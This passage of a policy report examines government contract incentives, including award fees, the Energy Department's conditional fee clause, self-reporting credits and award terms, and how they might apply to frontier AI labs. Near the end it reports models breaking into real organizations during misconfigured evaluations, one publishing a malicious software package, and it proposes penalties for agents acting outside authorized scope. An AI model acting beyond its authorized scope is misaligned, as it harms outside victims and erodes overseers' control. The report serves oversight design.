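| Mobile launch tower, Bechtel | $383 million | Almost $1.6 billion | Satisfactory (period ending September 2025) |

The two unsatisfactory ratings show that officials sometimes fail a contractor, but they came late. Boeing was due to deliver its first upper stage in March 2021, more than four years before its unsatisfactory rating. NASA says Dynetics began having significant problems in 2024, yet it rated the company "very good" that year. The rating fell to "good" and then to "unsatisfactory" in 2025.

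Bechtel's work on the launch tower was a major reason for the higher cost, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General. The auditors had earlier questioned nearly $6 million of award fees that NASA paid the company despite its weak performance. Bechtel improved somewhat once construction began, but the evaluation that rated it "satisfactory" in 2025 still listed many management deficiencies.

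The award fee was also small compared with the overruns. The tower contract originally offered $23 million in award fees, and its value later grew by about $1.2 billion. NASA had to cover the added development costs, and withholding all of the original award fees would have offset only about 2 percent of the growth. The auditors wrote that NASA had little leverage over Bechtel apart from the award fee.

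These ratings mostly concerned cost, schedule and management, so they don't show whether NASA officials would have withheld the fee because of poor safety work on a project that was on time.

### Why officials pay

The government usually can't replace the contractor halfway through a project, so the officials who judge the contractor also need its cooperation. GAO told the Senate that award-fee boards consist mainly of people directly connected to the program, and programs have to compete for money every year. A failing grade for the contractor could make the program look like a bad investment. The manager at Rocky Flats wanted the plant to resume operations, and part of his case for the higher rating was that EG&G was helping it do so.

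Withholding part of the fee also takes officials more work than paying it in full. Research cited by GAO found that many board members and fee-determining officials assumed the contractor should get the full fee unless they could point to specific failures. An official who starts from that assumption has to defend every deduction, and the contractor can appeal. Officials may well pay a few million dollars to avoid a dispute with a company they have to work with for years, though the studies did not measure how often this happens.

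A deduction is even harder to defend when the government is partly to blame. In 2018, NASA gave Boeing's upper stage a lower priority so that work could focus on another part of the rocket. By 2025, changes that NASA ordered had added $203 million to Dynetics's contract. NASA also hired Bechtel to build a new tower before settling the requirements for the upper stage, which was the main reason the tower was needed. A contractor could cite any of these facts to argue for a better rating.

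A contractor can also easily meet some criteria without producing good results. On one Navy ship contract, $28 million, half of the award fee, depended on management criteria that included responsiveness to officials and the quality of the contractor's proposals. An AI lab could likewise earn a high score for submitting safety reports promptly, even if the reports contained very little information.

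Officials may also not know about a problem when they set the fee. SpaceNews points out that many program managers are unaware of major problems while a product exists only as drawings. A model's dangerous abilities could stay hidden even longer.

### Designs that make it easier to refuse

In GAO's study, the clearest case of officials withholding a fee came after they gave up most of their discretion over it. The Airborne Laser, a missile-defense program, had paid its contractor 95 percent of the available fee despite rising costs and delays. In 2002, officials rewrote the plan so that the fee depended on a successful demonstration by December 2004. The contractor missed that goal and received none of the $73.6 million available. Another missile-defense program set up a separate $50 million pool for flight tests. One success in the first two tests would earn the contractor $25 million, while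 a miss would require it to give the government a $15 million credit.

These plans worked by making the award fee more like a milestone payment, so in an AI contract they would also push the lab to hurry. Officials would still have to judge how thorough the testing was.

A fee plan could make that judgment harder to distort by requiring an official who raises a board's rating to answer each deficiency in writing and change the scores for the areas affected. This requirement would have exposed the weak points in the EG&G decision. The agency also needs enough staff to do the evaluations and keep records. On one reconstruction contract in Iraq, staff workload and difficult conditions hindered efforts to hold boards during the work, and the Defense Department could not give GAO the board's scores on individual criteria.

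The government could also let someone outside the project judge safety. The Energy Department tried a weak version of this at Rocky Flats. Its safety office objected to EG&G's higher rating, partly because the board had rated the company no better than satisfactory in any area. But the safety office could only advise. Defense Programs, the headquarters office responsible for weapons work, had to approve the decision, and it supported the manager.

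A stronger version would give the safety office sole control of its part of the fee. In the AI example, safety accounts for $8 million of the $20 million available in each period, and a safety score of 60 earns the lab $4.8 million of that $8 million. Project officials who were pleased with the lab's progress could then be more generous only with the other $12 million. Safety evaluators who are not responsible for the schedule might ask for more testing than the project needs, but the lab would gain less by pleasing the people who most want the model finished. The evaluators would also need the deep access that METR describes, because without it they would be grading the lab's account of its own work.

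## Cutting the fee after a safety or security failure

An award-fee rating combines many kinds of work, so a contractor can have a serious accident and still earn most of its fee. The Department of Energy also uses a *conditional fee clause*, which lets an official cut any fixed or award fee the contractor has otherwise earned.

### The three degrees of failure

Companies that run the government's nuclear laboratories and plants work under the Department of Energy's *Conditional payment of fee, profit, and other incentives* (2024), a text dated December 2024. It makes each period's fee depend on whether the contractor and its employees met the contract's requirements for safety, health and the environment, and for protecting classified information. The size of the cut depends on the degree of the failure:

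| Degree | Cut in the fee otherwise earned | Safety examples | Security examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 26–100 percent | A failure that could reasonably be expected to kill or seriously injure a worker; having no approved safety management system | Losing Top Secret information, or creating a risk of losing it |
| Second | 11–26 percent | Not following the approved safety system; breaking a rule and nearly causing a major accident | Losing Secret information, or creating a risk of losing it |
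| Third | Up to 11 percent | Not correcting problems that inspectors have documented | Losing Confidential information; leaving known weaknesses unfixed |

A contractor commits a third-degree failure if it does not notify the department of a safety event when the contract requires it to. Under the stricter security rules, failing to promptly report the loss of Top Secret information is a first-degree failure.

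The contracting officer sets the size of the cut but must consider mitigating factors, which can reduce it below the usual range. These factors include how much control the contractor had over the event, what it had done to prevent the event, and whether it found the problem itself. An accident that happens while the contractor is helping in someone else's emergency also gets more lenient treatment.

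Under the clause, incentives for speed or low cost "shall never compromise or impede" full compliance with safety requirements. A contractor therefore can't use its schedule bonus as an excuse for failing to meet those requirements, but the bonus still gives the contractor a reason to hurry.

The total cuts for a period cannot exceed the fee earned in that period. If a bonus covers several periods, the department divides it equally among them, so a failure in one year of a five-year contract normally puts a fifth of that bonus at risk. A contractor that has already received the amount cut has to return it.

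The Department of Energy's *Conditional payment of fee, profit, and other incentives* is a similar clause for the department's other contractors that handle classified information or have a nuclear indemnity. It requires the contracting officer to get a senior official's agreement before cutting the fee, or before sparing a contractor whose failure would otherwise warrant a cut. Once someone has identified a failure, the officer therefore can't quietly overlook it. The June 2026 revision, in the department's *Part 942* (2026), keeps this requirement and the same percentages.

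### What the clause puts at risk

Suppose an AI lab has earned a $50 million fee for the year. A first-degree failure would cost it $13 million to $50 million, a second-degree failure $5.5 million to $13 million, and a third-degree failure up to $5.5 million.

A lab deciding whether to take a shortcut would also consider the chance of getting caught. The table multiplies that chance by the largest cut for each degree:

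| Chance of detection | First degree | Second degree | Third degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | $50 million | $13 million | $5.5 million |
| 50 percent | $25 million | $6.5 million | $2.75 million |
| 10 percent | $5 million | $1.3 million | $0.55 million |

If the shortcut is worth $3 million to the lab and the chance of detection is 50 percent, a fee cut of a little over $6 million is enough to deter the lab. At 10 percent, the cut would have to exceed $30 million, or 60 percent of the fee. The lab may also expect officials to choose a smaller cut than the clause allows, which weakens the deterrent further.

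The threat of a fee cut does not deter a contractor whose fee is nominal, like DuPont's one dollar at Hanford. It also does little to deter a lab that has already lost most of its fee to overruns or low ratings. At Berkeley, the University of California can earn a performance fee of about $10.9 million a year. If it had earned the full amount, the smallest first-degree cut would be about $2.8 million. A government that wants to rely on this clause therefore has to pay a fee large enough that the contractor would mind losing it.

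### The laws behind the clause

Congress first required these cuts in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2000, which added section 234B to the Atomic Energy Act to cover violations of the rules on classified information. The act for fiscal year 2003 added section 234C, which covers worker safety at contractors that the government indemnifies against nuclear accidents. Both sections required the department to define degrees of violation and set a fee reduction for each. For an indemnified contractor, the fee cut restores a little of the financial risk that the indemnity removes.

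The Department of Energy's old conditional fee clause let it cut a contractor's fee after a catastrophic event, even if the contractor had broken no rule. The new rule, published in the Federal Register (2003), allows a cut only if the contractor violated the contract. Kaiser-Hill's contract at Rocky Flats replaced the old clause with preset amounts.

The department published the draft in 2001. Sixteen respondents commented on it, and many of their comments led to milder terms. The department lowered the maximum cut from 50 to 25 percent for a second-degree failure and from 25 to 10 percent for a third-degree failure, close to the current limits. It also required officials to consider mitigating factors. Contractors also wanted a right to dispute the cuts. The department replied that they could appeal, but the clause gives the contracting officer so much discretion that a contractor would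 have to show that the officer acted arbitrarily or capriciously.

### The 2014 accidents at the waste repository

The best-documented use of the clause followed two accidents in February 2014 at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository for radioactive waste in New Mexico. A salt-hauling truck caught fire, and later that month a drum of plutonium waste packed at Los Alamos burst and released radiation. The department cut the fees of both the repository's operator and the Los Alamos operator.

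The Department of Energy's *FY14 Fee Determination Scorecard* shows how it calculated the fee for the repository's operator, Nuclear Waste Partnership:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Maximum fee for the year | $8,192,895 |
| Fee earned before the clause applied | $1,425,750 |
| First cut, 25 percent | −$356,438 |
| Fee earned back through recovery work | +$53,219 |
| Second cut, 50 percent of the remainder | −$561,266 |
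| Fee paid | $561,266 |

The company received about 7 percent of the maximum fee, but the clause accounts for only about $0.86 million of the $7.6 million it missed. It lost the rest because it could not dispose of waste while the site was closed, missed other targets, and received middling ratings. ExchangeMonitor reported in 2014 that the first cut, for the fire, would be about $2 million. It came to $356,438 instead because the percentage applied to the fee earned, which was much lower than the maximum. The clause therefore takes less from a contractor that has already lost part of its fee for other reasons.

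The Los Alamos operator lost far more, receiving $6.25 million of a possible $63.4 million after the department found a first-degree failure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident* (2015). NNSA's *Los Alamos National Security, LLC Fiscal Year 2014 Performance Evaluation Report* (2014) rated the operator's weapons work and wider national security work "very good", its operations "unsatisfactory", and the other two areas "satisfactory".

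Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *More WIPP Fallout* puts the fixed part of the fee at $17 million, so low ratings alone could not have produced so small a payment, and the department must have cut the fixed part too. The operator lost 90 percent of the fee even though the evaluation describes the waste failures as "self-disclosed". NNSA also shortened the operator's possible contract by two years.

### Y-12 and later cases

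In July 2012, intruders broke into the Y-12 nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee. Huotari (2013) reports in *Security breach costs B&W Y-12 $12.2 million* that the contractor lost its entire security-related fee and another $10 million for poor management. It still earned $35.9 million, or 59 percent of the available fee. The $12.2 million was about a quarter of what it would otherwise have earned. That would have been a second-degree cut under the current clause, but NNSA took the money through the annual evaluation instead.

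Federal officials said the contractor had since put new leaders in charge of security, replaced important sensors and repaired equipment faster, according to Oak Ridge Today's *Y-12 evaluation some excellent ratings but unsatisfactory on security UPF* (2013). The lost fee may have helped prompt these changes, but the publicity alone would have been a strong reason to act.

Later cuts were mostly smaller. The Los Alamos cases below come from NNSA (2016) and NNSA's *Fact Sheet, Preliminary Notice of Violation for Triad National Security, LLC* (2023). The repository case comes from ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP prime gets $890K fee deduction after workplace accident results in amputation* (2022). ExchangeMonitor also reported the Nevada and Y-12 cases.

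| Site and year of notice | Reason | Fee cut | How the department made the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada, 2015 | Missed performance objectives, including a chemical explosion | $2.05 million | Apparently the evaluation |
| Los Alamos, 2016 | Arc flash (an electrical explosion) | $7.24 million | A unilateral cut to the earned fee, as the clause allows |
| Y-12, 2020 | Weak precautions against an accidental chain reaction | About $800,000 | Annual evaluation |
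| Waste repository, 2022 | A worker lost part of two fingers | About $890,000 | A deduction of unclear type |
| Los Alamos, 2023 | Violations of nuclear safety rules | "Substantially reduced" | Annual evaluation |

These cases suggest that officials lower a rating more often than they invoke the clause, though the cases are not a complete record. *GAO Finds Energy Department Contractor Reviews Need More Cost Data* (Barber, 2019) reports that the department had "often" cut fees outside its normal reviews after accidents and other safety problems, but it gives no count.

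Large fee losses were rare. GAO reviewed 21 contracts and found that the department typically paid more than 90 percent of the available incentive fee. Contractors received less than half in only three instances, two after the repository accidents and one after an unsatisfactory security rating at Livermore in 2008. At least some contractors still receive most of their fee. ExchangeMonitor's *N3B picks up 95% of fee for fiscal 25* (2026) reports that the company cleaning up old waste at Los Alamos earned $15.8 million of a possible $16.7 million.

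How much a contractor can lose depends on whether officials use the clause or lower its safety rating. A lower safety rating reduces only the share of the award fee tied to safety, unless officials also lower other ratings or make a general deduction, as they did at Y-12. A cut under the clause applies to the whole fee for the period, including the parts earned through good work in other areas.

### Fee cuts and civil penalties

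The department can also fine contractors that break its safety and security rules. For a worker-safety violation, section 234C allows either a civil penalty or a fee cut, but not both. For violations of nuclear safety rules, the department has often chosen not to fine a contractor whose fee it had already cut. It proposed no civil penalties against either operator for the drum accident because both had lost fees and the Los Alamos contract had been shortened.

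The fines would often have been much smaller than the fee cuts. NNSA dropped a potential penalty of $139,500 for a 2017 event at Los Alamos because it had already considered the event when setting the fee, according to its *Fact Sheet, Preliminary Notice of Violation for Worker Safety and Health Violations* (2019). After four drums of radioactive sludge overheated and blew off their lids in Idaho in 2018, the department proposed a civil penalty of $580,700, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Fluor Idaho Has 30 Days to Contest $580K Penalty for Drum Blast*.

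If a fee cut replaces a fine, the contractor's extra loss is only the difference between them. Section 234C also limits the combined penalties on certain nonprofits to the fees the department pays them that year. A covered nonprofit that worked for no fee would face neither penalty under that section.

### Objections to cutting the fee

A fee cut usually comes after the harm, and it can't reverse an accident or recover stolen information. The clause also covers near misses, unsafe conditions and failures to fix known problems, so officials could cut the fee before anyone gets hurt, but the largest cuts came after an accident or a break-in.

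Some commenters on the 2001 draft worried that officials would penalize contractors for risk alone, since some risk is always present. The department replied in 2003 that it would cut the fee for a security violation only if the contractor had failed to meet its obligations and had caused damage, or could reasonably have been expected to cause it.

The cuts are also small compared with the value of the contracts. Los Alamos's maximum fee was about 4 percent of its budget. At the repository, the operator put the direct costs of the radiation release at $23.5 million by the end of August 2014, but it lost less than $1 million of its fee under the clause. To deter a contractor, though, a cut has to exceed what the contractor gains by breaking the rules. The department reimburses the cost of complying with its safety rules, so a contractor may gain little by skimping, and a modest cut may be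 enough. An AI lab could gain much more if a shortcut helped it release a commercial product first.

Concealment is a more serious problem. Suppose the lab with the $50 million fee has a first-degree safety failure and expects the minimum cut of $13 million if it reports the failure. If it hides the failure and officials find out, it may lose that $13 million plus another $5.5 million for not reporting. The lab then loses less on average by hiding the failure, unless the chance of discovery is above about 70 percent. Officials could respond to concealment with a much larger cut, but the clause doesn't require one.

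The department agreed in 2003 that it should not penalize contractors for reporting their own problems, and it made self-reporting a mitigating factor. This helps, but a contractor deciding whether to report doesn't know how much leniency it will get.

### Adapting the clause to frontier AI

An AI contract could use the same three degrees. One possible version would be:

| Degree | Model weights | AI agents | Reporting and correction |
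|---|---|---|---|
| First | The lab breaks its security plan, and someone steals the weights of a model above a capability threshold | The lab skips required controls, and an agent acts outside its authorized scope and causes serious harm | The lab conceals a first-degree event |
| Second | The same breach nearly leads to a theft, or exposes a less capable model | An agent leaves its authorized scope, but the lab stops it before it does serious harm | The lab fails to report a second-degree event promptly |
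| Third | The lab leaves a known security weakness unfixed | The lab does not correct repeated minor violations by its agents | The lab misses the deadline for reporting a minor event |

Unlike the department's safety rules, this version treats failing to report an event as seriously as the event itself. With a $50 million fee, concealing a first-degree event would add at least $13 million to the cut, compared with at most $5.5 million under the department's rules.

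The contract would first have to define what the lab must comply with. The nuclear clause relies on existing regulations and a safety management system that the department approves. An AI contract would need an approved plan for testing, security and monitoring, and someone outside the project to decide whether the lab had followed it.

Officials would also need to rank models by how much damage their theft could do. Nuclear contracts can use existing classification levels, but a model may become more dangerous during training, so the lab would have to update the model's ranking at set checkpoints. The contract should also state whether a partial copy of the weights counts as a theft.

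"Authorized scope" would need a written definition of the systems, accounts and tools that each agent may use. The contract would also have to make the lab responsible for what its agents do. The nuclear clause covers the contractor and its employees, and an AI agent is neither. Cutting the fee whenever an agent goes outside that scope, even when the lab followed every rule, would give the lab a reason not to check its logs. If the contract instead cuts the fee only when the lab breaks its own obligations, those obligations must include looking for such behavior.

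The reporting deadline should be a set number of hours after an employee or a monitoring system first detects the event. Otherwise, a lab could delay its report by claiming that its managers had not yet confirmed what happened. A dangerous test result should not count as a failure, because cutting the fee for it would punish the lab for finding what it was supposed to look for.

A theft of weights might also stay hidden until after the contract ends. The nuclear clause lets officials cut the fee for a failure they learn of later, but it describes refunds only during the contract and in a settlement at its end. An AI contract should state how many years the government has to reclaim the fee, and the government could hold back part of the money until that period ends.

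## Giving credit for violations the contractor reports itself

A contractor that pays a penalty for every violation it finds has a reason not to look for violations. The government can weaken that reason by reducing the penalty for violations the contractor reports itself, but a small reduction may have no effect. The Department of Energy has run such a program at its nuclear sites since 1995.

### When reporting pays

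Suppose a contractor discovers a violation that carries a $1 million penalty. The government has a 40 percent chance of finding it unaided, and reporting it earns a 50 percent credit. Reporting then costs the contractor $500,000, while hiding the violation costs it $400,000 on average. Reporting is cheaper only if:

full penalty × (1 − credit) < chance of detection × penalty for a hidden violation

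If hiding a violation carries no extra penalty, the credit in this example has to exceed 60 percent. The government could instead keep the credit at 50 percent and either raise the penalty for a hidden violation above $1.25 million or inspect enough to raise the chance of detection above 50 percent.

Persuading the contractor to look for violations is harder. Suppose the credit is 70 percent and there is a 20 percent chance that a violation exists. A contractor that doesn't look faces an expected penalty of $80,000 (20 percent × 40 percent × $1 million). One that looks, and reports whatever it finds, faces $60,000. The search is therefore worth at most $20,000 to the contractor, even though the credit is large enough to make reporting a known violation less expensive than concealing it. Punishing concealment more heavily doesn't help, because a contractor that never looked has nothing to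 conceal. The rules would also have to penalize it for violations it should have known about.

### The Department of Energy's rules

Part 820 of the department's regulations covers fines for breaking nuclear safety rules. Its enforcement policy, available on the government's eCFR website, makes early reporting by contractors the program's most important goal. The maximum fine is $262,614 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation can count as a separate violation. The base fine is 100 percent of the maximum for the most serious violations, 50 percent for the middle level and 10 percent for the lowest.

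Contractors report violations through a database called the Noncompliance Tracking System. According to DOE's *Supporting Statement for Noncompliance Tracking System* (2023), the enforcement office uses these reports instead of running its own site inspection program, which would be expensive. Other parts of the department do assess the sites. Reporting to the database is voluntary, though other rules require contractors to report certain events. The department expects contractors to enter violations that meet set thresholds. Contractors can record lesser ones in their own systems, and these count as reported if the department has access and the contractor hasn't seriously misdescribed them.

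A contractor that finds a violation and promptly reports it can get up to 50 percent off the base fine. Thorough correction can take off another 50 percent, while slow or barely acceptable correction can add 50 percent. The department can waive the fine if the contractor reported the violation before the department learned of it, began fixing it promptly and agreed to prevent a recurrence. It cannot do so if the violation was willful or if the contractor's response to an earlier violation should have prevented it.

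Two other provisions encourage contractors to look for violations. The department may waive the fine for an old design or installation error that a contractor finds through a formal search, if routine checks were unlikely to catch it. A contractor that is already correcting one violation may also avoid further action for others it finds with the same cause. Without this provision, the contractor would have good reason to keep its investigation narrow.

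A contractor usually gets no reporting credit when an accident reveals a violation that it could have found earlier. In the policy's example, a worker becomes contaminated because a work permit gave unclear instructions about protective clothing. The contractor could have noticed the unclear permit before the accident, so it gets no credit for reporting it afterward. The department may still give credit if the contractor's procedures were sound and its staff generally followed them.

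Hiding a violation can be expensive. If a contractor knew or should have known about a middle-level violation and let it continue for 30 days, the department could fine it for each day, for a total of about $3.9 million. But the policy is only guidance, and the credits are "up to" 50 percent, so a contractor that reports a violation can't be sure how much it will save.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approach

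The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates commercial reactors, uses a simpler scheme. Under the NRC's *Enforcement Policy*, a company normally earns credit for identifying the violation, for correcting it, or for both. The table compares the fines as a percentage of each agency's base amount:

| Who found the violation | Correction | Department of Energy | NRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Good | As low as 0 | 0 |
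| The company | Poor | 50–100 | 100 |
| The government | Good | 50–100 | 100 |
| The government | Poor | 100–150 | 200 |

The Department of Energy can't fine a contractor more than the legal maximum for one violation. The base fine for the most serious violations is already at that maximum, so the department can't raise it for poor correction unless it also counts extra days of violation.

If a company corrects a violation well, having found it first saves the whole base fine under the NRC's scheme but may save only half of it under the department's. The NRC makes an exception for less serious violations that weren't willful, if the company has no recent record of significant ones. The company can then avoid a fine by correcting the violation well, even if someone else found it. This is lenient toward first offenders, but it removes their financial reward for finding the violation first.

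### Reports, fines and refused credit

Contractors filed 222 reports in the department's database in 2019, 194 in 2020 and 213 in 2021. DOE's *Fiscal Year 2020 Enforcement Activities Overview* (2020) lists six enforcement outcomes for that year, or about one for every 32 reports filed in 2020. The ratio is rough because the outcomes include security cases, which the database doesn't cover, and many of them concern events from earlier years. None of the six outcomes included a fine, and four were warning letters.

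A contractor that reported a violation therefore ran little risk of a fine, though one that did not report may not have run much risk either. The number of reports doesn't show whether the credit works. The DOE Office of Price-Anderson Enforcement's *2005 Annual Report* also counts 222 reports, all on nuclear safety, whereas the recent totals include worker safety. Nuclear safety reports have probably become less common since 2005, either because the sites became safer or because contractors report less.

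Enforcement has since increased. The DOE Office of Enterprise Assessments' *Fiscal Year 2025 Year-End Report* (2025) lists 18 outcomes. Two concerned nuclear safety, and both were letters. The office also says that contractors that identify, report and correct their violations will avoid enforcement unless the actual or potential consequences are significant. The protection is therefore weakest for serious violations, which the government would most want to hear about.

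The NRC fines few companies too. The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2017 counts 62 notices for significant violations with no proposed fine, and nine actions with fines totaling $95,900. Some companies probably avoided a fine just by correcting the violation well, so the figures don't show how much reporting it themselves helped.

The department can refuse credit. According to EHS Today, when it fined Kaiser-Hill $522,500 for its failures at Rocky Flats in 2003, it gave a reduction for only one violation, which the company had corrected thoroughly and promptly. It gave none for the others because Kaiser-Hill had identified the problems incompletely, failed to report them or corrected them badly. At Fermilab, the laboratory discovered from routine badge readings, months after a project ended, that a worker had received an unplanned radiation dose. The operator reported it in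 October 2022, but the case still ended in a consent order, a negotiated settlement, according to Holman and Miller, who direct two of the department's enforcement offices.

The credit is also worth less than it appears because the department tends to waive fines after cutting fees. In its *Preliminary Notice of Violation* (2024), NNSA calculated a $1,020,000 penalty for the contractor at Y-12 after considering mitigating factors, then waived it because officials had withheld $1,056,544 of award fee. DOE's *Department of Energy Cites Fluor-BWXT Portsmouth LLC for Nuclear Safety Program Violations* (2021) describes a similar waiver after a $2.6 million fee cut. A discount on a waived fine has no value to the contractor, so the credit has to apply to the fee as well. The department treats self-identification as a mitigating factor in fee cuts but does not set a percentage for it.

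The Y-12 case also shows how a warning can fail to reach anyone who would report it. In April 2023, a crew was dismantling an old machine, and one worker twice asked to pause because the sludge in its pipes might be fissile, meaning that enough of it in the wrong container could start a chain reaction. The crew was told, wrongly, that the sludge was not fissile, and later that the right people had been called. Workers collected liquid from the machine in a five-gallon bucket, an unsafe shape for fissile material. Three days later, a safety officer learned of the concern and confirmed that the worker was right. A discount for self-reporting does little good if a company's supervisors dismiss the workers who notice problems.

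### Evidence from environmental and aviation programs

The best-studied program is the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy. A company that finds a violation through systematic checks, discloses it within 21 days and fixes it can avoid the punitive part of the fine entirely. The agency can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rule.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also inspected them less, which further rewarded reporting. But the facilities chose to disclose, so they may have been better managed, or already improving, in ways the data didn't capture.

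Other results are less encouraging. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared violations disclosed under the policy with those the agency found itself. The disclosed violations were typically minor, and more of them concerned paperwork than emissions. *Do Environmental Audits Improve Long-Term Compliance?* (Evans, Liu and Stafford, 2011) found that audits had no significant long-run effect on Michigan manufacturers' compliance with hazardous waste rules.

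Inspections seem to matter as much as leniency. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them. This fits the reporting condition, since a company that expects inspectors has less to gain by hiding a violation.

Aviation programs go further in protecting individuals. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, and NASA removes names from the reports. Accidents and crimes don't qualify. The reports have alerted regulators to many hazards, but they can't provide an accident rate because nobody knows how many events go unreported.

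A company can also abuse such a program. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines disclosed to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. According to the FAA, the airline then flew those aircraft on another 1,451 flights before completing the inspections. An FAA supervisor let it do so. The airline later paid $7.5 million to settle the case. Credit should therefore depend on stopping the unsafe activity, as the Department of Energy's policy requires.

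The Transportation Department's inspector general criticized a related program for airline employees in *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* (2009). The FAA had not compiled the reports well enough to spot national trends, and its vague guidance left room for abuse. A government that collects reports from AI labs would need staff to read and compare them.

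### A lab that finds a problem with its model

An AI agent that acts without authorization may put the lab in breach of its contract, so a reporting credit makes sense there. Crossing a capability threshold is a different matter, because it is not a violation. The lab's main reason to keep quiet is the halt that follows, and no discount on a fine makes up for that. (The contract could pay the lab for declaring the threshold reached.)

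A halt can also undermine the credit for reporting real violations. Suppose a lab that hides an agent's unauthorized action has a 40 percent chance of being caught and losing $13 million of its fee, while reporting the action leads to a halt that costs the lab $10 million. Even if the credit cancels the whole fee cut, reporting costs the lab $10 million, and hiding the action costs it an expected $5.2 million. To make reporting cheaper than hiding, the government would have to raise the cost of getting caught above $25 million or cover more than $4.8 million of the cost of the halt.

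On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. To report an event like this, a lab has to search its old logs, trace the effects on other people's computers and admit that its own test setup was at fault.

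About three months passed between the earliest of these evaluations and the public disclosure. Whether the report counts as prompt depends on when the lab first learned of the breaches, so a contract would need to require records of that date. An official applying the nuclear policy might refuse credit even for a prompt report, because checking the setup before each run could have caught the mistake. But refusing all credit would be unwise if the lab found the breaches by reviewing old runs that nobody else was likely to examine.

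An AI contract could fix the credit in advance, for example at 80 percent for a violation the lab finds through its own monitoring and 40 percent for one that an outside victim would probably have reported anyway. To get either credit, the lab would have to stop the unsafe activity and preserve its logs. Engineers should also be able to report directly to the government's inspectors, so that a manager who dismisses a warning can't keep it inside the company.

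## Rewarding good work with a longer contract

A contractor that expects to keep working for the government has more to lose than this year's fee. An *award term* uses this incentive by giving a contractor that performs well in one year another year at the end of its contract, without competition. The Department of Energy has offered award terms at several of its laboratories, and the operator of Los Alamos both earned and lost them.

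### How a contractor earns and loses years

Edwards (2000), in *Award Term*, traces the idea to Thomas Jordan, a civilian Air Force employee. The Air Force first used it in 1997, in a contract with McDonnell Douglas for F-15C fighter simulation services. The contract ran for seven years, and excellent work could extend it to 15.

An ordinary option also adds time to a contract, but the contractor has no right to it. The government can let the option lapse, or use it even if the contractor's work is only acceptable. Under a true award term, according to Edwards, a contractor that meets the criteria is legally entitled to the extension, provided the government still needs the work and has the money. The government then has to extend the contract or formally terminate it.

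NASA promises its contractors less. Under its *Award term* rule, officials can cancel an earned year that has not begun if the contractor's work declines in a later year, and they owe the contractor no compensation. They can also change the criteria without the contractor's consent. When a commenter asked whether NASA had to grant a year once a contractor had met every condition, NASA replied that the decision was discretionary (Federal Register, *NASA Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement*, 2017). This makes NASA's award term close to an option with a higher standard. Edwards warns that too few ways out could leave a government stuck with a bad deal, while too many would weaken the incentive.

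The nuclear laboratories' clauses fall somewhere in between. The table compares NNSA's *LANS Prime Contract* (2009), for Los Alamos, with Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Section F.2*:

| | Los Alamos | Brookhaven |
|---|---|---|
| Base period | About 7 years | 5 years |
| Extra years available | 13 | 15 |
| Failures to earn a year before eligibility ends | 4 | 3 |
| Earned years at risk after a serious failure | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |

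Brookhaven's operator needs a minimum score on every individual goal as well as good overall scores. Excellent physics therefore can't make up for poor safety, as it could under the weighted award-fee plan described earlier.

### What five extra years are worth

Suppose an AI lab has a five-year contract with a fee of $50 million a year, and good work would earn it five more years on the same terms. The extra fees total $250 million, but the lab won't receive the first of them until the end of year six. At a discount rate of 10 percent, their value today is:

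$50 million × (1/1.1⁶ + 1/1.1⁷ + 1/1.1⁸ + 1/1.1⁹ + 1/1.1¹⁰) ≈ $118 million

This is about 2.4 times a single year's fee. A safety failure that made the extension 20 percentage points less likely would cost the lab about $24 million, or nearly half a year's fee, on top of any immediate cut. The extension loses much of this value if the lab is impatient or doubts that the project will last:

| Situation | Value of the extension today | Cost of a 20-point fall in its likelihood |
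|---|---|---|
| Lab discounts at 10 percent | $118 million | $24 million |
| Lab discounts at 20 percent | $60 million | $12 million |
| Lab is 75 percent likely to leave after year five anyway | $29 million | $6 million |
| Project has a 20 percent chance of ending each year | $22 million | $4 million |
| Project will certainly end within five years | Nothing | Nothing |

If the lab earns the extra years one at a time, failing to earn one shortens the contract by its last year. For a lab that would otherwise have stayed for ten years, that last year is worth about $19 million today.

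The extra years may also pay less. At Los Alamos, the maximum fee started at about 4 percent of the laboratory's budget but was 3 percent of estimated cost in the award-term years.

### Promises that no court can enforce

A contract can't specify everything the two sides want from each other. A government may want the lab to investigate a strange test result thoroughly, and the lab may want an assurance that officials won't quietly mark it down for the delay. A court would struggle to tell whether either side had kept its word. Economists call an agreement enforced by the prospect of future dealings, rather than by courts, a *relational contract*.

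The standard theory comes from Baker, Gibbons and Murphy's *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (2002) and Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003). A promise holds only if breaking it would gain a party less than it would lose when the relationship broke down. If the other side always finds out and ends the relationship, the condition in its simplest form is:

gain from breaking the promise ≤ (yearly value of the relationship − yearly value of the best alternative) ÷ discount rate

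Suppose the lab earns $50 million a year from the government and could earn $30 million by putting the same people on other work. At a 10 percent discount rate, the relationship is worth $20 million ÷ 0.1 = $200 million to the lab, so it would keep a promise if it stood to gain less than $200 million by breaking it. If the government would notice a broken promise only a quarter of the time, the limit falls to $50 million. If the other work would pay $60 million a year, the lab has no financial reason to keep the promise.

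The condition applies to the government too. Suppose the government saves $30 million a year because its labs trust it, which is worth $300 million at the same discount rate. An official who will change jobs in two years may count only the first two years of savings, about $52 million. If switching to a faster lab would save $100 million now, that official may break a promise that the government as a whole should keep.

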